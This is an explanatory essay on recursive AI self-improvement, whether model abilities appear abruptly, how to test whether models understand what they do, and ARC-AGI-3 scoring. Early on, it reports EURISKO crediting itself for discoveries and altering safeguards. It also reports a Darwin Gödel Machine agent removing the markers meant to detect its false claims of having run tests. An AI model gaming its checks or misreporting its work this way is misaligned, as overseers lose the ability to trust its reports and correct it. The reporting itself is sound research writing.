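One of EURISKO's new rules soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Since the rules could alter any safeguard he wrote, he had to put some of the code where they couldn't change it.

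EURISKO also stopped making progress. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown concluded that AM had worked partly because its mathematical ideas were very short pieces of code, so a small random change often produced another meaningful idea. In longer, more complicated code, most small changes produce nonsense. Lenat decided that the program knew too little about the world to choose better changes, and he spent the following decades on a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. In the simple model, *r* was below 1, and Lenat's morning sorting kept the process going.

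Modern language models can propose changes that are much better than random ones. Self-modifying designs existed in theory before these models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, which could rewrite any part of its own code if it first proved that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible for most practical software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests its changes instead.

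The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a coding agent made of a language model and a simple harness. The agent examines its own failures on programming tasks and edits the harness to create a new agent. Software tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it still works. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, even a mediocre one, because a change that doesn't help at first may make a better one possible. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second set of programming tasks, it rose from 14% to 31%.

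The agents made themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to write several solutions and choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes instead, progress was slower. So there was real feedback, in that the improved agents were better at improving agents. But people kept the language model's weights and the tests fixed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process also stayed unchanged. An agent that can rewrite only its harness will eventually reach the limits of the model inside it.

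The machine also gamed its scoring, as EURISKO had. Zhang and colleagues asked one agent to stop producing false reports that it had run tests. It got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect those reports.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, improves programs other than itself. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores the results. Language models propose edits, software runs and scores them, and the best versions are edited again. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

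AlphaEvolve also improved part of the software that trains Gemini, the language model it uses. According to Google, this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. So AlphaEvolve helped to produce its own successor, but only slightly, and the researchers said each round of this feedback took months. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs.

### Whether AI research now feeds on itself

AI research can speed itself up without any single program rewriting its own code. Companies use their models to write code and run experiments, and the results go into the next model. Writers disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, two members of Cunningham's team say some people use the term for any feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's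 *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that greater AI participation in research doesn't by itself show sustained self-improvement, which requires the improvements from one round to increase the capacity for the next.

Most of the evidence about what happens inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

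These two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share would have to pass one half before this kind of automation alone could double the pace, assuming the index measures shares of researchers' time.

The effect appears larger in other figures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers' total output more than doubled, if each line of code is as good and concise as before. That is a large assumption, because a model can easily write three lines where a person would write one. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

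Anthropic's staff have also estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. In a review of one of the company's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) said a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR had seen this in its own 2025 trial, where experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

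In a test run outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if it were a conference submission.

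The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both stopped with more than half of the budget for the model unspent, although they could see how much was left.

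The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. Over dozens of revisions, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of designing better experiments. They had accurate feedback but used it poorly, whereas the problem in the last section was the lack of a reliable verifier.

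Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw almost all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and nobody has published the same test on them. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Agents often beat human experts when they have a score to improve, such as how fast a small model trains, and do much worse when they have to decide what would answer the question.

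That pattern could produce a real but narrow acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities that help with optimising algorithms from the broader abilities that most work requires. Gains in the first kind could drive their own further improvement while the second kind hardly improved. A company's training methods might then improve very quickly without its models getting much better at, for example, judging whether a historical argument is sound.

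### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate whether the loop has reached the critical point. They multiply three quantities. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

The first is the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The paper takes both as tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. The last is how much a model's ability rises when algorithms improve, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining results on many benchmarks into one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training computation grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and the paper assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as the extra computation they save would.

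The middle quantity is how much one more index point adds to research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, this has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Nobody has measured it directly, so the paper estimates it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point has added about 9%. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6, which the paper takes as a sign that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

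A value of 0.6 would still matter. Put into the simple model as *r*, it would eventually multiply growth from other sources by about 2.5. The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold every year. Staff may also have overestimated their fourfold gain, and in a METR survey technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Repeating the calculation with these alternatives gives:

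| Yearly improvement in algorithms | If AI makes researchers 2× as productive | If AI makes them 4× as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination gives a number above 1, and it relies on a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. All four numbers are also calculated as if a gain in staff productivity were an equal gain in research effort, though effort depends on chips as well as people. So feedback is probably still below the critical point, but the uncertainty is too large to say how far. The paper also says the value of each extra point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The METR note says an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

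Forecasts vary just as widely. In a 2025 METR study, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that one measure of AI progress would triple its growth rate by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also reports disagreement among participants at a July 2025 expert workshop, some of whom saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

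Better measurements would narrow the range. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes tracking the strength of the feedback, how well improvements carry over to the next system, how long each cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Companies could publish much of this. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running their own models for research.

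### Whether abilities appear abruptly

A system's abilities might jump even without self-improvement. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities emergent, because nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a problem has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve 11% of such problems. At 85% it will solve 20%, at 90% 35%, and at 95% 60%. Accuracy on each step rises by the same amount each time, but the share of problems solved rises by more each time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers in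 arithmetic, the sudden jumps turned into steady improvement.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. An engineer who needs a correct design can't use one with an error in one of its ten steps. Someone who pays only for complete solutions will see a model go from nearly useless to useful over a short period, even if its accuracy on each step improved gradually.

How sudden a rise in ability feels depends on whether anyone can check the answers. With a reliable checking program, a model that succeeds 11% of the time is already useful, because 20 independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 90% of the time. Without one, the user can't tell which of the 20 answers are right. So we should expect abilities to appear more gradually in formal mathematics than in fields where checking an answer is as hard as finding it.

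Longer tasks need higher accuracy per step, so tasks of different lengths seem to become possible suddenly at different times. An average over many of these tasks will look smooth.

Scores on the Epoch index have risen fairly steadily. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found one change of pace, in April 2024, after which scores grew about 90% faster than before, at roughly 15 points a year. This was before agents were doing much AI research and around the time companies were developing reasoning models, so a new training method introduced by people explains the change better than self-improvement does. From GPT-5 to Astra, the pace was about 16 points a year.

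Ordinary growth in resources can account for that pace without any acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At 6.5 points for each factor of *e*, this adds 9 to 10 points a year, and algorithms that get three times more efficient each year add about 7, for a total of 16 or 17. This is a rough check, because companies have published little about their training computation since 2024. Research that agents do this year may also not affect scores until next year's models. On the same scale, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is worth less than a tenth of a point.

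A steady line on this index doesn't mean that ability grows steadily, because nobody knows the right units for ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this point with chess ratings. Computers' Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The index could show a change of pace, but not whether the underlying growth is fast or slow.

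### The analogy with human evolution

People who expect a sudden jump in ability often point to our own species. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and have never built a city. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, so a modest change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Herd expects a jump partly because of this comparison. If Deutsch is right that no halfway stage exists between minds like ours and all others, a jump would be unavoidable.

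Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue that returns on improving a brain didn't shrink quickly. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He warns that this is a great oversimplification. He also argues that AI could grow faster than humanity did, because people have never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves larger or faster brains, while an AI system could.

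Human history fits poorly with a sudden jump in ability. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the time between, people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and built no cities. Most of the growth in human power came later, with little change in the brain, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. A larger brain may have made this possible, but a human who grew up alone would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

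Language models have already absorbed much of human culture through pretraining, so an AI system can't repeat the human rise in ability just by gaining access to that culture. It might do so by building up new knowledge of its own and sharing it, and the ease of copying a trained model would help.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised another difficulty in 2018. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and having children, not for science or technology, so large gains in technical ability may have been available long before anything favoured them. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would normally find such gains earlier and in smaller steps. This makes a jump less likely, but companies can also overlook gains. They train models to predict text and do well on tests, and if good habits of thought contribute little to either, as Herd suspects, they could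 still have missed an easy improvement.

The human case also suggests looking for critical size in groups rather than in individuals. Fermi's chain reaction needed many bricks of uranium because no single brick could sustain it. Turing thought most individual minds were subcritical, yet human societies have produced new ideas from old ones for thousands of years. Many AI agents working together might do the same before any one of them could alone, but only if they can build on each other's contributions. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received largely correct criticism but mostly answered it with caveats.

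## Whether correct answers show understanding

Rising benchmark scores mean more correct answers, but a system can reach the same correct answer in different ways. It may have seen the answer in training. It may use a shortcut, such as a word in the question that usually goes with the right answer. Or it may work the answer out from a general model of the subject. All three methods can score equally well on familiar questions. When the questions change, the remembered answer may no longer be right and the shortcut may lead to a wrong one.

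*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The model did this reliably, but it used some actors' names as a shortcut because they had appeared mostly in reviews of one kind. When the researchers replaced a name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review, the model often changed its answer.

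Memorization is harder to rule out, because training text includes many published tests. Keller and Eisenmann review one such dispute about theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. In one standard test, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. GPT-4 matched people on published tests like this but scored about 10 percentage points below them on a set written from scratch. In an earlier study, from 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often answered as if the person could not see inside.

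Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors Ullman reported disappeared when the question stated that people can see into a transparent bag. The model may have been able to represent beliefs but failed to work out what transparency implies. So a changed question can expose a weakness, but identifying that weakness takes a further experiment.

### What would count as evidence

Chen and colleagues, whose two programs for predicting falling objects appeared earlier, distinguish evidence of understanding from understanding itself. Suppose two scientists agree that the look-up table scored higher than the equation. One thinks understanding is performing well, so the table understands more. The other thinks a score is only a clue to what is inside a program, and concludes that the equation understands more. Rerunning the test won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree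 on the scores.

The framework has two main accounts of understanding, one based on internal models and one based on abilities. Either can include extra requirements about the system's history or experience. The table applies them to whether a chatbot understands anxiety.

| What understanding requires | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| The right internal model | Internal states that correspond to the features of anxiety and affect what the chatbot says |
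| The right abilities | Good answers, including about unfamiliar cases |
| The right history | A connection, through training or conversation, to people who have had anxiety |
| The right experience | An accepted way to tell what, if anything, the chatbot feels |

Under the history requirement, two systems can differ in what they understand even if they are identical in every other way. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over months of conversation. A stranger who resembled Alex closely enough would have left the therapist in the same state. We may still want to say that it understands Alex and not the stranger, though no test of its answers or internal states could show the difference. The experiments in this section provide evidence about models and abilities, but not about history or experience.

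In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three tiers of understanding to look for inside a network.

Conceptual understanding requires features. As a language model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers from one layer of calculation to the next. A feature is a direction in which those numbers can change, and it represents a particular thing or property. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active when the model processed the bridge's name in several languages or pictures of it. When they strengthened the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

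State-of-the-world understanding requires a model to connect its features in ways that match facts. For example, its features for Michael Jordan might activate its feature for basketball. The model must also be able to keep track as the facts change.

Principled understanding requires the model to replace separate facts with a compact procedure, called a circuit, that produces them. The best-known example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, then, after much longer training, suddenly began to get new examples right. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it was treating numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network used several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, to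 identify the answer precisely.

### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann later concluded that large language models are rarely this tidy. In their 2026 paper, they call the models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. For 36 + 59, one mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the answer is near 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95.

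On one account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts that match the structure of the problem closely enough to give reliable answers. The model has to contain such parts, activate them and apply them to the right situation, and they have to control the output. Understanding is deeper when the parts are more accurate and general, and firmer when the model uses them more consistently.

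A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a sound mechanism for the task, because other mechanisms may have outweighed it. In one study, a model had a circuit for checking whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements sounded plausible. Switching off one mechanism is also inconclusive, because another may take over. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task and kept finding different ones, with little overlap.

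The claim that a model understands a task it fails may be impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that something interfered with the understanding. The claim becomes testable only when researchers find the reliable mechanism supposedly behind the understanding and strengthen it. Rai and colleagues did this with models that made mistakes in matching opening and closing brackets, and in some cases accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. Without a result like that, the simpler conclusion is that the model can't do the task.

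### A map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues first presented the most thorough experiment of this kind as evidence against understanding. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks built like GPT-2 on taxi routes through Manhattan, without giving them a map. Each route was a string of symbols listing the start, the destination and every turn. The best network, trained on routes that wandered at random, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

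Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the network's routes implied. The map included streets that can't exist, some of which passed over other streets. When the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi to turn away from its destination, the network performed much worse. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the true map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, first tested whether the network trained on random routes kept track of the taxi's position. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal state over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average for all intersections. The result was a direction, *u*, for each intersection. On new rides, comparing the network's state with the average for each intersection identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time.

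That shows the information is there, but a network may contain information that it never uses. So the researchers tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose a destination and two intersections next to it, X and T, from which the taxi would need different turns to arrive. They let the taxi drive to X and then edited the network's state, *h*, once:

*h* → *h* + 1.5*u*(T) − 1.5*u*(X)

If the network was using its record of the taxi's position, then after the edit it should choose the turn that would be right at T, even though the taxi had reached X. It did so in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and an edit using random intersections worked only 8% of the time. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked for 94% of them in more than half the trials.

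To test whether the network's map also included streets, the researchers put the internal direction representing an intersection into the network, gave it a turn, and recorded which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also found an internal signal for which way the destination lay. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places.

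The implied map looked so wrong because the network has only 1,600 numbers to represent 4,516 intersections, so the directions that represent them overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position can weaken, and noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Vafa's tests included such situations, which almost never occurred in training.

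Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the correct position back into the network after every move. The share of long rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. With forced detours, the share of rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which removed only about a quarter of the failures. So losing track of the taxi explains most of the strange streets, but this repair leaves most of the detour failures.

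The dispute also concerns only one of the networks. Two others had learned from efficient routes, and they did far worse on the same measures:

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with some variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

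The first network was smaller, but the other two were the same size. Vafa's conclusion still looks right for the networks trained on efficient routes. A driver who always takes the quickest route learns little about the rest of the city. People had also chosen the routes each network learned from.

Similar experiments on general language models cover much less. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in her upper right abdomen. When asked what other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which was not mentioned in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about a poor appetite, which fits a competing diagnosis. This is good evidence that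 the diagnosis affected the answer, but only in this one case.

A study of Llama-3.1-8B found a more general mechanism, in which the model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about hours, weekdays and months. Asked which month is eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn this into February. The principled tier requires this reuse of one procedure for several kinds of question.

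### Orbits without Newton's law

In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues asked a harder question, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A model might predict planets' positions accurately without having learned why they move that way. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of an orbit. Newton's law of gravitation goes deeper, because Kepler's laws follow from it together with his laws of motion. It gives the force between two bodies as

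*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

The researchers trained a network to predict the next position in simulated orbits, which it did very well, and then gave it a small amount of extra training to predict forces. If the first round of training had already led it to represent orbits using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. Software that searched for a formula to fit those predictions found a complicated one unlike Newton's, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed when the researchers gave them some of the forces and asked for the rest, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data.

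A network can predict an undisturbed orbit by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing along it, without calculating any force. Its predictions would be wrong if a passing star pulled the planet off course. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction didn't require Newton's law, so nothing in training strongly favored learning it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that three changes can repair the failure. The original network treated positions as separate symbols, so at the start of training its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. One change makes the representations of nearby positions similar from the start, another keeps small errors from building up, and the third limits how much of the orbit's history the network can use. The network learns a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit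 when given a long history, and a Newtonian model based on forces when given a short one.

Some simple mechanics suggests why a short history helps. If a planet's last two positions were *x*₁ and *x*₂, its next position a short time *t* later is approximately

2*x*₂ − *x*₁ + *at*²

where *a* is its acceleration. Two points are too few to trace the shape of an orbit, but the network can make a good prediction if it works out *a*, which depends on the force at that moment.

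So networks of this kind can learn Newtonian mechanics. But the people who shortened the history already knew that the next position depends on the present state and not on the distant past, and they built this important part of the physics into the learning method. The network would have relied more on its own resources if it had learned that restriction itself.

### Good definitions and bad examples

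A person who can define a concept can usually use it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But they often failed to recognise, write or edit examples of concepts they had just defined.

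GPT-4o once correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Researchers called this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

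A memorised definition would explain GPT-4o's first answer but not its last, in which it correctly judged its own rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann therefore think "Potemkin" may be the wrong word, since there is something behind the façade. They suggest that one part of the model produced the explanation and another wrote the poem, without the first controlling the second, but they say the answers alone can't show whether this is right. Nobody examined GPT-4o's internal workings, so the example establishes only that its abilities didn't fit together as a person's normally would. On Hills's account, understanding requires the abilities to come together, so this is already a serious failure.

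### When a sound explanation doesn't lead to a good decision

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) measured how often explanation and action diverge. The study mainly tested Claude Opus 4.5 and used GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model looked at measurements, explained what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

One task was to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler (software that turns code into machine instructions) processed them. The measurements gave only indirect evidence of what was happening inside the chip. The other task was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network, where the model had direct access to the errors and other relevant quantities.

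| Job | Changes that improved performance | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the image network | 60% | 90% |

According to the model's explanation, its change to one program would reduce how often the chip failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the other job, the model correctly attributed the network's instability to a new training method, but its remedy raised the error on test images from 0.77 to 1.17.

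Chacón Sartori calls the pattern a coherence paradox because the explanations were consistent and fluent in both tasks, so a reader could not tell from them which kind of failure was happening. The result about faster programs is more troubling for claims of understanding, because the model probably relied on rules of thumb from its training text and was wrong about why they work. Knowing what is wrong without knowing how to fix it is much more ordinary, as when a doctor correctly diagnoses an illness but chooses a treatment that fails.

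The percentages may be unreliable. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. A correct explanation could also fail this test if the measurements were too crude. The jobs also differed in how many possible changes the model could choose from, with 12 in one and 24 in the other. In a follow-up experiment that varied how much feedback the model could see, its changes succeeded only 20% to 33% of the time on average, which seems inconsistent with the main figure of 72%. The study gives good reason not to treat a convincing explanation as proof of a sound decision, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often the two diverge.

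### Whether people would pass

People fail many of these tests too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. People with certain brain injuries give even stranger explanations for their actions, and sincerely believe them.

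Claude's account of its own arithmetic is wrong in a similar way. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying, but its internal mechanisms did something else. People also often misdescribe how they think about things they understand, so a false account of one's own thinking doesn't rule out understanding. The compiler result is different because the model was wrong about the program it was trying to improve, not only about itself.

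Most people would also fail the orbit test. When psychologists asked college students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, many drew a path that kept curving, though the ball would go straight. Kepler didn't know Newton's law, but he clearly understood something about the planets. A system that fails the test lacks one deep principle, but it may still have a shallower understanding, as Chen and colleagues' framework allows.

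People often use shortcuts too. Schoolchildren sometimes solve word problems by adding whenever they see "more" and subtracting whenever they see "less". Adults are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. A commuter who has driven the same route for years may get lost when one road is closed.

A test that works for people may not work for machines. Exams can be short because human abilities tend to go together. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always write one, so a teacher only needs to check the explanation. GPT-4o, however, explained a rhyme scheme correctly but failed to follow it. Professional exams have the same problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a law graduate with a high score also has experience and general abilities that a model may lack.

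Two different standards seem fair. If ordinary people fail a test, passing it can't be a requirement for understanding. But a model may have to pass more tests than a person before we can conclude that it understands, because we can't assume that having one ability means it has the others.

People who find that they can't explain a familiar mechanism can also work through it on paper and correct their mistakes. Reasoning models do something similar when they write out intermediate steps. In Chacón Sartori's study, longer reasoning cut the rate of mismatches between the models' explanations and their actions from 50% to 20%, but it didn't improve their results.

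### What would make the claim hard to resist

The case for understanding would be strongest if one system passed tests of behaviour, intervention and transfer on the same subject. A future version of the orbit model, for example, would need to predict what happens in conditions it wasn't trained on, such as a solar system with two suns. Success would rule out memory as the explanation and make a simple shortcut unlikely.

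Researchers should also be able to find the internal quantity that stands for a sun's mass and change it. Doubling it should double the planet's predicted acceleration, while doubling the internal distance instead should reduce the acceleration to a quarter. The same edits should change the model's explanation of the orbit and its advice on when a spacecraft should fire its engine. These results would answer the worry raised by GPT-4o's poem and by the compiler experiment, because the same piece of knowledge would guide both the model's statements and its actions.

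Finally, what the model had learned should help it with something new. Given a few examples of tides, it should learn to predict them much faster than a similar network that had never seen an orbit. The result would count as the system's own achievement only if people had not built the answer into the data or the learning method. They partly built it in when they shortened the network's history.

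Nobody has published all of this for a single system. The Manhattan network passed the intervention test, but it covered only one city and still handled detours poorly. Llama reuses its addition circuit, but arithmetic is a narrow subject. Researchers have tested the largest models' behaviour far more than their inner workings, partly because outsiders usually can't examine the weights. These tests only require researchers to find the parts of a model that matter for one subject, so they don't depend on a full map of a large model, which may not be feasible.

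Someone who thinks, as Searle did, that no program can understand anything would not be persuaded even if a system passed the test. Critics who suspect memorisation or shortcuts would find a pass harder to dismiss, because they would need to describe a shortcut that works under new conditions, responds correctly to changes in mass and distance, and helps with problems about tides. Such a shortcut would be very hard to tell apart from knowing how gravity works.

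## How the transition could be recognised

A model that passed every test about gravity would have shown that it understands gravity. People can also learn to make sense of subjects they have never met. To recognise a machine that did the same from its own resources, we would have to test how it learns something new and record what people contributed.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought skill alone was little evidence of intelligence, because it can come from vast amounts of practice or from knowledge that programmers built in. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Someone who becomes a decent club player after a thousand games is far weaker, but may be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His definition fits Sutskever's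 complaint that language models need far more examples than a teenager does.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's earlier tests used puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses games, so the player also has to decide what to investigate and work out the goal.

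Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The opening level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas, like the idea that objects persist and can block one another.

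Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that any one person solved them all. It published 25 of the games, keeps 55 for testing companies' models and reserves another 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, its score for the level is

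*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. Because the ratio of the baseline to the system's actions is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a system that reaches five times the human count.

Later levels count for more. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels, in which the AI system never finishes the last one:

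| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The system scores 4.03 out of 15, or about 27%. It solved four of the five levels but took too many actions on three of them. Even if it had been faster than people on all four, its score could not have exceeded 10/15, or 67%, because the foundation caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. The overall result is the average of the scores across games.

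A score of 100% takes more than typical human ability, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline. An ordinary player who failed to finish some of the games would score below 100%.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

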